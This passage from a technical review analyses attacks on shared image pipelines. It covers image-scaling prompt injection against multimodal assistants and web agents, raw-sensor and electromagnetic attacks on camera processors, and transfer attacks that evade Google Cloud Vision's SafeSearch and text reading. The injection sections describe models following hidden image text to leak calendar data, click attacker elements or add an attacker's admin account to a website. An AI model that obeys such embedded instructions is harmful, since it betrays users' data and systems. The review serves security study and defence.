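Unlike the systems in the opening section, which had a separate head for each task, an assistant uses one model for all of them. The user chooses the task by typing a request, such as for a caption, a menu translation, the total on a receipt or a calendar entry based on a poster. If the assistant shrinks the upload before passing it to the model, all these requests depend on the same shrunken copy, so an attacker can get hidden text to the model without knowing what the user will ask.

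The possible damage depends on what the model is allowed to do. The hidden text may only cause a false caption if the model can do nothing but write captions, but it may expose private data if the model can send email. Connecting a new tool to an assistant therefore makes an old flaw in its resizer more dangerous.

Several products may also depend on one back end, the part of a service that runs on the provider's servers. Vertex AI Studio, the Gemini website and the programming interface all give access to Gemini models. They may still use different resizers, because an app can shrink a picture before sending it, or a server can shrink it after receiving it. Trail of Bits demonstrated the same weakness in several products, but it identified each system's resizing method separately and didn't report whether one image worked on all of them.

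### An attack that learns from the model's answers

Two later studies tried to measure how well such attacks work. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) built a program that alters an image, sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash and uses the answer to choose the next alteration, for up to 50 rounds. It scores each version higher if the attack succeeds and lower if the change is more visible or the model is less confident. According to the abstract, the success rate was 84.5 percent, compared with 32.1 percent for static attacks, which don't adapt to the model's answers.

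The rest of the paper doesn't support these two figures. It reports 87 successes in 100 trials with one search method and 91 in 100 with another, and contains no results for static attacks. According to the abstract, the attack also cut the accuracy of decisions in multi-step tasks by more than 45 percent, but the results include no multi-step experiment.

The definition of success is a bigger problem. The paper's reported success rates are identical to the rates at which the altered images caused "unintended classifications or responses". A model can give an unintended answer simply because noise has spoiled the picture, and the program's score does not require a readable instruction to appear after resizing.

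The results fit that simpler explanation. Success rates were between 86 and 92 percent for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing, which Zeeshan and Satti take as a sign that the attack is general. Such similar rates are surprising for a scaling attack, which has to target the pixels that a particular resizer uses. Testing the same altered images without shrinking them would have shown whether resizing mattered. The changes were also larger than the paper's term "imperceptible" implies. With the first search method, their average size corresponds to a PSNR of about 21 decibels, far below the 40 decibels used for the adversarial perturbations in the opening section.

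Even the reported effort is inconsistent. Successful attacks with the first method took 23.4 rounds on average, and each round needs at least one call to the model, but the paper reports only about 12.5 calls per trial. The average attack time of 127 seconds would allow only about five calls at the stated 26 seconds each. *Chameleon* also tested only one model and 20 images, so it is weak evidence about hidden instructions.

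### A stricter test with smaller effects

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to work short instructions into textured scenes such as woven baskets and dense forest. They combined 30 instructions with 10 kinds of scene to make 300 test images of 512 by 512 pixels.

Each model saw an image at full size and again after it had shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Both times, the researchers asked for a detailed description and for any text the model could see, and another model compared the answers with the hidden instruction. The attack succeeded only if the instruction was missing from the first answer and present in the second:

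$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-b_{512}^{(i)}\right)b_{64}^{(i)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, and $b$ is 1 if the model reported the instruction at that size and 0 otherwise. An image whose text is readable at both sizes doesn't count, because resizing revealed nothing new. A merely confused answer doesn't count either, although it could have in *Chameleon*.

On this test, the success rate was 54.33 percent for Gemini-3-Flash, 57.67 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60.33 for GPT-4o and 62.67 for Qwen3.5-Plus, or 58.75 percent on average. The better of two existing image generators averaged 41.08 percent. The researchers chose 64 pixels as a stress test and don't claim that the models in use shrink pictures that far. They also tested the same images at larger sizes:

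| Size after shrinking | Scaling ratio β | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 | 5.60% |

At 128 pixels, the rates ranged from 7.0 percent for Gemini-3-Flash to 30.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. At 224 and 336 pixels, no model exceeded 10.7 percent, so these images rarely worked unless the system shrank them severely. *Chameleon* doesn't establish a similar limit, because its success rate doesn't separate the effect of resizing from that of noise.

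The bound doesn't extend to every scaling attack. The final size and the scaling ratio changed together in this experiment. At 336 pixels, the small copy still resembles the original, so a model is unlikely to find text in one and miss it in the other. The study didn't test, for example, shrinking a 4,096 by 4,096 pixel picture to 512 by 512, which would again give a ratio of 8. It also didn't test images like those from Trail of Bits, which exploit the exact pixels that a particular resizer samples. The 5.60 percent therefore doesn't estimate the risk to Gemini CLI.

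### From reading an instruction to obeying it

A model may report hidden text when asked without obeying it, so Zhao and colleagues also tested two *web agents*, AI systems that operate web pages. Each page had ordinary controls, ten elements that belonged to the attacker, and one of the 300 images. An agent counted as compromised if it took an action relevant to the attack, such as clicking one of the attacker's elements.

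With Gemini-3-Flash, the agent reported the hidden text in 67.67 percent of runs but was compromised in only 4.00 percent. With GPT-4o, the figures were 30.33 and 3.67 percent. The compromise rates for the baseline images were 2.33 percent with Gemini-3-Flash and 1.67 percent with GPT-4o, so the new attack added five and six compromised runs out of 300, respectively.

These rates are low even though the task favoured the attacker. The agents had instructions to look for and identify hidden text, which an ordinary user wouldn't ask for. The page also displayed each image at its full 512 pixels, so the experiment doesn't show whether resizing caused the actions. The researchers conclude that the attack can influence an agent but can't reliably hijack it.

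A low success rate can still matter if an attack is easy to repeat. An attacker who places an image on a busy website may need it to work on only a few of the agents that visit. But clicking an element on a test page is less serious than sending out someone's calendar, and a model may be less likely to do the latter, though the study didn't test this.

### Comparing several sizes with ScaleGuard

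Zhao and colleagues first tried to remove the hidden text with ordinary filters, including area averaging, median filtering and JPEG compression. None helped, as 68 percent of the attacks worked without a filter and 67 to 69 percent worked with one.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that area averaging stops scaling attacks, because Quiring and colleagues tested pictures hidden in isolated pixels, which averaging dilutes. The instructions in the newer images consist of broader patterns of light and dark that survive averaging, so safe resizing can't remove them. A person might notice these patterns from a few steps away. The study includes no claim that people can't see them, and its criterion depends only on the models' answers.

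The researchers then built ScaleGuard, a detector that checks whether different sizes of an image contain the same text. It compares the 512-pixel version with nine smaller ones, made with three resizing methods at 256, 128 and 64 pixels. If the smaller versions consistently contain text that is missing from the large one, ScaleGuard rejects the image.

In a test with 70 attack images, the ScaleGuard detector reduced the number of successful attacks from 43 (61.4 percent) to 17 (24.3 percent). It rejected none of 70 matching harmless images. The researchers then gave an attacker access to the detector and retrained the image generator once on examples that had evaded it. On 40 new attack images, ScaleGuard reduced the number of successful attacks from 17 (42.5 percent) to 6 (15.0 percent). Of the attacks that worked without the detector, about 40 percent got past it before the retraining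 and 35 percent afterwards.

These figures aren't comparable with the 58.75 percent in the main experiment, because the defence test used a small open model and a different judge. The threat appeared much smaller when the researchers repeated the first test with a judge that required an exact match. Only 15.7 percent of the attacks then worked without the detector, and 5.7 percent worked with it.

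One round of retraining is also a weak test. Gao and colleagues defeated the median filter described in the previous section by redesigning their search around it, and this study didn't try anything comparable against ScaleGuard. Zero false alarms among 70 harmless images is consistent with a true rate of about 4 percent, which would be too high for a service that handles millions of uploads. Each check also requires the detector to examine ten versions of an image, and the study doesn't report how long this takes.

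ScaleGuard could also miss an image built for one particular resizer, because the text might not appear at any of the nine combinations of size and method it tries. A product's operator knows which combination the product uses and could add it to the check, so that the detector examines the same picture the model receives.

### Upload limits, previews and confirmation

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads and not downscaling them at all, rather than relying on the least vulnerable resizing algorithm. If the product then passes the image on at its original size, no resizer can reveal hidden text. The limit has to match what the model accepts, since a higher one leaves some shrinking in place. Such limits are inconvenient because phone photographs often exceed them. If an app shrinks the photographs automatically to fit, the resizing still happens, but on the phone instead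 of the server. Trail of Bits warns that mobile devices may be at greater risk, because they more often enforce fixed image sizes and their standard software includes weak resizing methods.

Where downscaling is necessary, the firm wants users to see a preview of what the model receives, even in command-line programs. The preview has to come from the same final copy that goes to the model, because one created separately with another resizer may again show a harmless picture. A correct preview would have exposed the text in the calendar demonstration to anyone who looked. But people may stop looking after many harmless previews, and software that sends images to a model automatically has no user to show them to.

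The strongest defence, according to Trail of Bits, is to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive tool call. This also protects against instructions from any other source, such as documents and web pages. It would have stopped the calendar theft if the confirmation request had made clear which data would go to whom and the user had read it. Frequent requests may lead users to choose "always allow", which removes the protection.

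A newer attack that doesn't use resizing tests the limits of all three measures. IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026) reports that DeepKeep, an AI security vendor, placed nearly invisible text in images in a public code repository. According to DeepKeep, models including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed instructions in images that they would have flagged and refused as ordinary text. The article gives no success rates, and DeepKeep has a commercial interest in the problem, so the finding needs independent confirmation.

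In one of DeepKeep's tests, a developer asked for a simple information page on a website, and the model also added a login system with an administrator account for the attacker. An upload limit wouldn't have helped, because the attack works at any size the model can read. A preview would have contained the text, but people can hardly see it. Asking the user for confirmation offers less protection here than in the calendar case, because the developer had asked the model to change the website and had good reason to approve the edit. The developer would have had to read the new code to notice the extra account.

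## The camera's image processor

The attacks described so far begin with a finished image file. In a car or robot, the camera first has to build each image from electrical readings. The *image signal processor* does this before any resizer or encoder runs, so every task that uses the camera may depend on it.

### From sensor readings to a picture

An image sensor is a grid of cells that measure brightness but can't distinguish colours. Manufacturers therefore cover each cell with a colour filter, most often in the Bayer pattern, which repeats a block of one red, one blue and two green filters. The output, called *raw data*, has one number per pixel. A colour picture needs three, so the image processor estimates the other two.

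Li and Chen list the usual steps in *Adversarial RAW* (2022). The processor subtracts the value that a cell records in darkness, repairs defective pixels and adjusts the colours to the lighting. *Demosaicing* then fills in the missing colours from neighbouring pixels. If the four green pixels around a red one have values of 96, 100, 100 and 104, a simple method gives the red pixel a green value of 100. *Denoising* smooths out random errors, and colour and tone correction improve the picture's appearance. Finally, the processor converts the picture to a standard format and may compress it, which can discard fine detail. Kühr and colleagues note that the details vary by manufacturer. The processor can also scale the picture, so the vulnerable resizer described in earlier sections may be inside the camera system.

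An automated vehicle can use the same processed picture to detect objects, plan routes, combine camera and laser data, and supply the driver's display. Software often also uses it to set the exposure for later pictures, so an error in one picture can affect the next. A second camera that feeds the same processor adds little protection against a fault in that processor, unlike an independent sensor with its own processing.

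### A scaling attack that starts from raw data

Li and Chen moved the image-scaling attack one stage earlier. Their attacker changes the raw data so that the image processor itself produces the attack image. The attack minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{mn}\,\|h(S_R)-h(A_R)\|_2^2 \;+\; \frac{c}{m'n'}\,\|T-\text{scale}(h(A_R))\|_2^2$$

Here $h$ is the image processor, $S_R$ the original raw data, $A_R$ the altered raw data and $T$ the hidden picture. The first term keeps the full-size picture close to the original, and the second makes the resized picture match $T$. The divisors correct for the two image sizes. A larger $c$ makes the hidden picture clearer but the manipulation easier to see, and the researchers chose $c = 2.5$.

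To reduce the loss step by step, the attacker needs its *gradient*, which describes how a small change to each raw value would alter the loss. The attacker can calculate the gradient for a simple pipeline with known code, but commercial processors are often secret, and some of their operations have no usable gradient. Li and Chen therefore trained a neural network to imitate the processor. They ran raw patches from a public dataset through the target pipeline and trained the network to produce the same finished pictures. The attacker computes the changes on the imitation, then feeds the altered raw data to the real pipeline.

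The researchers attacked OpenISP, an open-source software pipeline. They made 100 altered raw files and tried five hidden pictures with nearest-neighbour and bicubic resizing. A VGG-16 classifier always gave the resized picture the same label as the hidden one.

The 100 percent success rate is based only on labels. The researchers also wanted to keep the loss, which measures the change to the raw data, below 0.0250. With bicubic resizing, two of the five hidden pictures exceeded this limit (0.0251 and 0.0271). If the loss is the mean squared change on a scale from 0 to 1, as the formula suggests, the limit corresponds to a PSNR of about 16 decibels. Quiring and colleagues had counted anything under 15 as a failed attack. Li and Chen didn't ask human viewers whether they noticed the manipulation.

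In further tests with 50 altered raw files each, the attack always succeeded against VGG-19, ResNet, Inception-v3 and Baidu's online animal classifier. The object detector YOLOv5 also gave every attack image the hidden picture's label, but the researchers reported no scores for its bounding boxes. They didn't test segmentation or the built-in processor of a real camera. They fitted the hidden pictures to each model's input size, so the results don't show that one raw file can mislead models for several tasks.

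This attack still relies on the resizer's sparse sampling, and the image processor only preserves the attacker's pattern. Area averaging should therefore stop this attack too, though Li and Chen didn't try it. They applied average and median filters to the raw data, which cut the success rate to zero, but the classifier still mislabeled some pictures. They explain that the filter window mixes altered and clean points. Neighbouring raw values also belong to different colours, so a filter that ignores the Bayer pattern may do further damage.

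### Who can reach the raw data

Li and Chen assume that the attacker can rewrite the raw data but don't demonstrate a way to do so. One way is to open the device. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that CSI-2, the usual link between sensor and processor, neither encrypts the data nor verifies their source. Shops sell adapters that convert HDMI video to CSI-2, so someone with access to the hardware can replace the sensor's output with a prepared video.

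Kühr and colleagues rated an earlier attack on this connection as low risk despite its major impact, because it required special hardware, several experts and access within ten centimetres. Cheap adapters make the hardware less of a barrier, but the attacker still has to reach the cable. An ordinary adapter may also not work in cars, because their cameras often use a proprietary format to send CSI-2 data over longer distances.

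An attacker may also attack through the vehicle's network. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) considers someone who takes over a more exposed control unit and then alters the video sent from a camera to the driver-assistance controller. They can make the vehicle stop by inserting a picture of a stop sign or a red light.

An attacker with that much control can insert the stop sign directly and has little need for *Adversarial RAW*. Hiding a picture until the resizing step helps only if a person or another program checks the full-size image, for example on the driver's display or in a recording. The attack is therefore better evidence that image processors preserve malicious patterns than that vehicles face this threat.

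### A neglected stage and newer attacks

Kühr and colleagues reviewed 42 security papers on camera pipelines for automated vehicles. Only five concerned the stage that contains the image processor, while 14 concerned the physical scene, 15 the sensor and eight the applications. The reviewers conclude that the processor has received little security research compared with the other layers, although every camera pipeline has one. Research on improving the processor's pictures is much more common.

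Four of the five papers present attacks and one presents a defence. The review rated each attack a medium risk, three on a scale of five, under an automotive security standard. Their potential impact was major, but two of them required the attacker to break into the vehicle's software first. With so few papers, the ratings are weak evidence of the processor's overall safety. Research may be scarce partly because outsiders can't easily study a proprietary design.

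*ISPCloak* (2026), which uses the image processor to fool deepfake detectors, describes two related lines of research. Some attackers simulate the processor while designing a printed patch or projected pattern, so that it still works after the camera processes the image. Others exploit the peculiarities of one camera's processor to make a pattern that works only with that camera. Both kinds of pattern enter through the lens, so the attacker doesn't need access to the camera's raw data.

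Attackers can also use radio interference to corrupt the data that reaches the processor. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* that the cable between sensor and processor also acts as an antenna. A strong signal can corrupt a row of raw data in transit. The receiver drops that row and puts the next one in its place, so blue readings end up where the processor expects green ones. Demosaicing then computes the wrong colours for all the following rows until the loss of another row restores the pattern. This leaves a coloured strip across the picture.

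The researchers simulated such strips, between one and 20 per image at random positions, and measured how much various models lost:

| Task | Score | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | accuracy | 16 to 31% |
| Object detection | mAP at 0.5 overlap | 19 to 51% |
| Instance segmentation | mAP at 0.5 overlap | 10 to 53% |
| Face recognition | accuracy | 6 to 22% |
| Depth estimation | similarity to the true depth map | 0 to 1% |

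Instance segmentation draws a separate mask for each object. The most relevant result for shared stages comes from Mask R-CNN, a network that computes boxes and masks from one backbone. Its detection score fell from 0.69 to 0.34 and its segmentation score from 0.53 to 0.25, but these averages don't show whether both outputs failed on the same images. The near-zero loss for depth is also uncertain, because the researchers masked the predictions with the true depth map, which may hide errors.

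The simulation used one demosaicing method and left out most other steps of a commercial processor, but those steps may not help much against the attack. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) cites earlier studies that found image processors can't remove the effects of such interference, even though they are designed to clean up noise.

Distance limits the threat more. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the antenna caused visible strips from a few centimetres away, but none at 20 centimetres with a 3-watt signal. A stronger or better-aimed signal might reach further, but the experiment didn't test this.

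The same study proposes a detector that monitors cells at the sensor's edge that manufacturers cover to block light. Their readings should stay nearly constant, so a sudden spread in the values indicates interference. On the sensor where the detector best separated normal from attacked frames overall, it missed 2.7 percent of attacks and gave false alarms on 2.7 percent of normal frames at the same threshold. At 30 frames per second, that would mean almost one false alarm per second, so a vehicle would need to set a stricter threshold or require several suspicious frames in a row before raising an alarm. The detector has the advantage of checking the raw data once for all tasks. It might miss an attacker who replaces the whole data stream, because the attacker could also supply normal values for the covered cells.

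### Using a camera pipeline as a defence

An image processor can also disrupt an attack. In *All You Need is RAW*, Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021) built a filter to remove adversarial perturbations. It converts a finished picture back into estimated raw data, then processes that data into a picture again. They reasoned that the perturbations don't fit the statistics of real sensor readings.

A neural network $F$ first estimates the raw data. Two pipelines then turn them into pictures: $G$, a neural network that imitates an image processor, and $S$, a conventional software pipeline. The filter blends the results:

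$$I = 0.7\,G(F(I')) + 0.3\,S(F(I'))$$

$I'$ is the incoming picture and $I$ is the one the vision model receives. $G$ is better at removing the perturbation, while $S$ preserves fine detail. The researchers trained $F$ and $G$ on 20,000 pairs of raw and finished pictures from a phone and a Canon camera, with no attack images. They used the same filter for every task.

They tested it with several attacks, including projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the model's gradient in many small steps. With a budget of 4 steps out of 255 per colour value, the scores were:

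| Task | Model and dataset | Score | Best earlier filter | RAW filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | ResNet-101, ImageNet | accuracy | 50.05% | 66.17% |
| Segmentation | DeepLabV3, COCO | mIoU | 42.32 | 49.59 |
| Detection | Faster R-CNN, Pascal VOC | mAP | 47.22 | 60.23 |

Classification accuracy under PGD fell from 66.17 to 47.29 percent when the researchers trained on artificial raw data instead of real raw data. The tables contain no scores for unattacked pictures, so they don't show how much the filter lowers accuracy in normal use.

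A more serious limitation is that the attacker in these tests computed the perturbation against the vision model alone, ignoring the filter. Zhang, Dong and Heide also tested classification with BPDA, an attack designed to get around filters that block the gradient. It runs the real filter but substitutes a simpler function when calculating the gradient. Under BPDA, accuracy was 38.85 percent for ResNet-101 and 36.43 percent for Inception V3. The earlier filters reached at most 6.39 percent, but the researchers had slightly modified their own filter for this test. They didn't run BPDA on segmentation or detection, so the scores for those tasks apply only to attackers who ignore the filter.

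The filter's protection against better-informed attackers depends partly on $S$, which the researchers added because it has no usable gradient. *Adversarial RAW* suggests a way around this. Li and Chen trained a network to imitate a software pipeline of this kind, then used the imitation's gradient. An attacker could try the same with $S$, and anyone with a copy of the neural networks $F$ and $G$ can calculate their gradients directly. If the attack worked, it would threaten every task behind the filter, because they all share it.

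## Google Cloud Vision: one altered image against four services

Outsiders usually can't tell whether the tasks of a commercial vision service share an encoder, because the company keeps its models secret. An attacker may still want several tasks to fail at once. *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of pornographic pictures that carry the web address of an illegal business. A website may run one program that detects explicit content and another that reads text, and block a picture if either flags it, so the advertiser has to evade both.

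Lu and colleagues used a public classifier to compute changes to images, then sent the altered images to four Google Cloud Vision services. They didn't query Google while computing the changes or train a copy of its models. All four services did much worse on the altered images.

### Flattening a middle layer

Their attack, *dispersion reduction*, needs no labels and isn't designed for a particular task. It targets the *activations* of one layer in a neural network, which are the numbers that the layer passes to the next. In a useful layer these numbers vary widely, because some respond strongly to what is in the picture and others don't respond at all. The attack changes the image to make the numbers more alike. Lu and colleagues compare this to lowering the contrast of a photograph until nobody can make out the objects, but the attack lowers contrast inside the network, and the photograph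 itself still looks much the same.

The measure of spread is the standard deviation:

$$\min_{x'}\ \text{std}\big(F_k(x')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le 16$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one and $F_k$ the activations of layer $k$. The program alters the image using the gradient of the standard deviation, as other attacks use the gradient of their loss. After each change, it clips the colour values so that none differs from the original by more than 16 steps out of 255.

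Suppose a layer has four activations, with values of 8, 0, 0 and 0, and a high first value means "dog". The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 4. If the attack moves every value halfway to the mean, they become 5, 1, 1 and 1, and the standard deviation falls to 2. If it moves them all the way, every value becomes 2, and later layers receive no information about which feature the picture contained.

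Lu and colleagues support the idea with a linear argument. If the score for the correct class is a weighted sum of $n$ activations $a$ with weights $w$, moving each activation a fraction $t$ of the way to the mean changes the score by

$$\Delta y = -t\,(n-1)\,\text{Cov}(w,a)$$

A correctly recognised picture tends to have high activations where the weights are high, so the covariance is positive and the score falls. In the example, $t$ is 0.5 and the covariance is 2, which gives the drop from 8 to 5. The same reasoning applies to any score that a detector or text reader computes from these features. A lower score doesn't guarantee an error, because the scores of wrong answers may fall too. This reasoning also doesn't explain why a different network should be affected. To explain that, the researchers hypothesise that the early layers of most vision networks detect similar simple features,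 whatever the task.

Attacking a middle layer usually worked better than attacking an early or late one. In the first layers, the perturbation budget stops the attack from lowering the standard deviation very far. Near the output, the standard deviation is already small, leaving little to remove. *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), the first version of the work, compared a shallow, a middle and a deep layer of two source networks on 1,000 images. The middle layer did the most damage in five of eight comparisons. With ResNet-152 as the source, the deep layer did more damage than the middle layer to both object detectors.

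### The test on Google's services

The four services were Labels, which names the contents of a picture; Objects, which draws boxes around the objects it detects; SafeSearch, which rates explicit content; and Texts, which finds and reads words. Lu and colleagues took 100 images from ImageNet to test Labels and Objects, 100 from a set of pornographic pictures for SafeSearch, and 100 from COCO-Text for Texts. They kept the samples small because Google charges for the services.

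They compared their method with two older attacks that push a classifier towards a wrong label. One uses momentum, which carries the direction of earlier steps into the next, and the other also transforms the image at random before some of the steps. These were the scores after each attack:

| Source network and attack | Labels, accuracy | SafeSearch, accuracy | Objects, mAP | Text location, average precision | Words read correctly |
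|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, momentum | 41% | 62% | 42.6 | 38.2 | 15.9% |
| VGG-16, momentum and random transformations | 39% | 57% | 36.5 | 29.9 | 16.1% |
| VGG-16, dispersion reduction | 23% | 35% | 32.9 | 20.9 | 4.1% |
| ResNet-152, dispersion reduction | 25% | 31% | 33.3 | 34.6 | 9.5% |

Google's labels don't match those of the datasets, so the researchers treated its answers on the original images as correct. The clean baseline is therefore 100 in every column. The row called "baseline" in their table, with 82.5 percent for labels and 73.2 mAP for objects, lists the best published scores of other models. The label score therefore fell to 23 percent from 100, not from 82.5.

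An accuracy of 23 percent therefore means that Google's top label stayed the same for 23 of 100 images. This measure is harsh for a service that returns several correct labels. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) shows a picture of a baseball for which Amazon's service returned "Sports" first, "Sphere" second and "Baseball" third. A top-label score would count an attack as a success if it only swapped the first two. The SafeSearch figure is easier to interpret. It means that 65 of 100 explicit pictures no longer received a rating of "likely" or "very likely".

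The experiment also lacks a control with random noise of the same size. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) had already shown in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* that impulse noise on an average of 14.25 percent of the image could completely change the output of Google's service, and that a noise filter mostly restored the original answers. Such noise is far cruder than a change of at most 16 steps, so sensitivity to noise probably can't explain the whole effect. But without the control, nobody can say how many of the 77 changed labels would also have changed with random noise.

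The perturbation was also not very small. Capping the change to each value at 16 steps guarantees a PSNR of only 24 decibels, while Pulfer and colleagues used half that cap and held their images to a PSNR of 40 decibels. Attacks in the table with the same cap can still change an image by different total amounts. This matters because Mao and colleagues found that the total size of a change predicted transfer to cloud services much better than the largest change to any one value.

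The study's biggest gap is that it doesn't count the images on which every service failed, though fooling them all with one image was the attack's purpose. It shows only individual images that fooled the services. The researchers tested SafeSearch and Texts on different pictures, so we can't tell from the results how often one pornographic picture with a web address would have passed both. They tested Labels and Objects on pictures from the same collection but report only separate scores.

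### Detection and segmentation on open models

The same study includes larger tests on public models, in which the researchers used three classifiers to create altered images and tested them on five object detectors and two segmentation networks. On 1,000 images each from COCO and Pascal VOC, dispersion reduction left the detectors with an average of 12.8 mAP and the segmentation networks with 20.0 mIoU. The tables list no scores for the unaltered images. On 5,000 ImageNet images, the researchers again scored each model against its own output on the unaltered images, and scores fell from 100 to 7.4 for detection and 16.9 for segmentation.

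Lu and colleagues' averages overstate the advantage of dispersion reduction over older attacks. On COCO and VOC, they report 12.8 mAP under their own attack and 16.7 under the best older one, where a lower score means a stronger attack. But the older method's average combines 20-step and 100-step runs, while dispersion reduction always ran for 100 steps. With only the 100-step runs included, the older method averages 14.7, and the gap shrinks from 3.9 points to about two. The older attacks on Google's services ran for only 20 steps, so the margin there may be inflated too.

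This hardly weakens the finding about shared weaknesses, and may even strengthen it, because cross-task transfer evidently doesn't depend on one particular loss function. The momentum attack on VGG-16 targeted only classification but still cut Google's word recognition to 15.9 percent.

### Similar features or a shared encoder

Google's four services may have run on one encoder, but the experiment can't establish that. Images computed on VGG-16 also fooled two open detectors built on other networks. They left YOLOv3, which is built on DarkNet-53, with 17.0 of 100 points on ImageNet, and SSD, which is built on MobileNet, with 4.1. Since a perturbation can transfer between separate networks, the result at Google would look much the same whether or not the services shared an encoder. The result does support the hypothesis that vision tasks rely on similar early features.

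To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator needs images that work on one encoder and fail on others. Dispersion reduction is poorly suited to making them because it transfers so well. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reports more selective attacks on four guard models, which judge whether an input is safe. The altered images succeeded in 75.6 to 85.9 percent of cases on the model they were made for and in 0.7 to 3.7 percent on the others, a gap the paper attributes to different vision encoders.

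Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) developed a test of this kind for single classifiers in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*. For each candidate encoder, they altered a plain grey image until the encoder produced nearly the same features for it as for a photograph. The altered image often looks like noise to a person. A classifier built on that encoder should give both images the same label, while one built on a different encoder usually won't. Using 100 such pairs for each of seven candidates, and only the top label from each classifier, the method identified the right encoder for all 126 classifiers.

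It sometimes named one of the seven encoders when the classifier used none of them. This happened in 5 of 18 cases for classifiers built on an eighth encoder and in 5 of 36 for classifiers trained from scratch. Accuracy also fell to 83 of 126 when the classifiers used the encoders without their last two blocks of layers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers extract generic features such as edges and textures, which don't identify a particular encoder. This fits the hypothesis behind dispersion reduction and means that a test for shared encoders should use deep layers.

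Nobody appears to have tried this on Google's services. An investigator would send the same pairs to Labels, Objects and SafeSearch. If all three returned matching answers for pairs made for one candidate, but not for pairs made for other candidates, a common encoder would be the best explanation. The investigator could first check how reliable the test is across tasks by running it on open models with documented encoders. According to *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026), for instance, the vision-language models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the same version of the encoder CLIP, while InstructBLIP uses another.

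A negative result would prove little, since Google may use a private encoder that outsiders can't put on the list. Even a positive result wouldn't show whether the services share one encoder pass or run identical copies of the encoder. The difference doesn't matter to an attacker, because identical copies compute identical features, and a known encoder is vulnerable to a task-agnostic attack in both cases.

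### The victim's own preprocessing

Many transfer experiments feed the altered image directly to the victim model, without the resizing and cropping that a working system would do first. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of skipping this preprocessing, using 5,000 ImageNet pictures and a budget of 8 steps. They computed a basic attack on ResNet-50 and tried it on other classifiers. The victims' average accuracy under attack was 86.16 percent without their normal preprocessing and 87.79 percent with it.

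The missing step had slightly exaggerated the attack, as errors fell from 13.84 to 12.21 percent, or by about an eighth. Ordinary resizing and cropping therefore hinder an attacker but provide little defence, and improving the attack had a far larger effect. When Li and colleagues combined several ways of varying the image during the calculation, average accuracy across all their source networks dropped from 91.58 to 42.42 percent, even with the victims' preprocessing in place.

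These figures cover only classification. They are a reason for caution about laboratory results that leave out preprocessing, but they don't weaken the Google result, because the images uploaded to Google went through whatever preprocessing its services normally apply.

### Later tests on commercial systems

Mao and colleagues had less success with cloud services. They made 36,000 altered images for each of two tasks, object and gender classification, using 180 combinations of source model, training data and attack. They tested the images on services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. Transfer attacks performed poorly on average, although some combinations succeeded consistently. The source models were modest, trained or adapted on only ten object classes, and the researchers didn't test whether an image made for one task also disrupted another.

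Newer tests mostly cover only image labeling. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) shows a few images to which Google Cloud Vision assigned the attacker's chosen label, including "American lobster" with a confidence of 0.89. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025), the attack succeeded on 86 percent of 50 images at Baidu and 80 percent at Aliyun. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) covers four Chinese services and also reports their scores on unaltered images. Those scores matter because they averaged only 60.28 percent, which the momentum attack from 2018 reduced to 31.05 percent.

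*One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) comes closest to a cross-task test. Its images were designed to mislead the open model Florence-2 in captioning, detection and two other tasks, and the researchers showed some of them to GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4V mistook cats for dogs, but the researchers describe the trial as preliminary and limited in scale, and they give no separate success rate for each task. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) includes an example in which Claude Opus 4.6 received a picture of a woman altered to match an encoder's features for a man, but this also tests only one kind of question.

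No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the four-service experiment, and work on open models gives reason to doubt the effect would be as large today. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that perturbations computed for matching images with text were notably weaker against captioning and object localisation. The researchers changed the dataset along with the task, and often the model too, so they can't say which change was responsible. Google's models have probably changed as well. *Requirements of API Documentation* (2020) criticises cloud vision services for changing without clear notice to developers. The 2019 scores describe the services as they were then, and a new test would need a new clean baseline.

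## Public image encoders reused under many tasks

Outsiders can't tell whether Google's vision services share an encoder, but many other developers build on encoders that anyone can download, and they often name the one they use. An attacker can download the same encoder and calculate a perturbation on it directly, without building a substitute network or querying the finished product.

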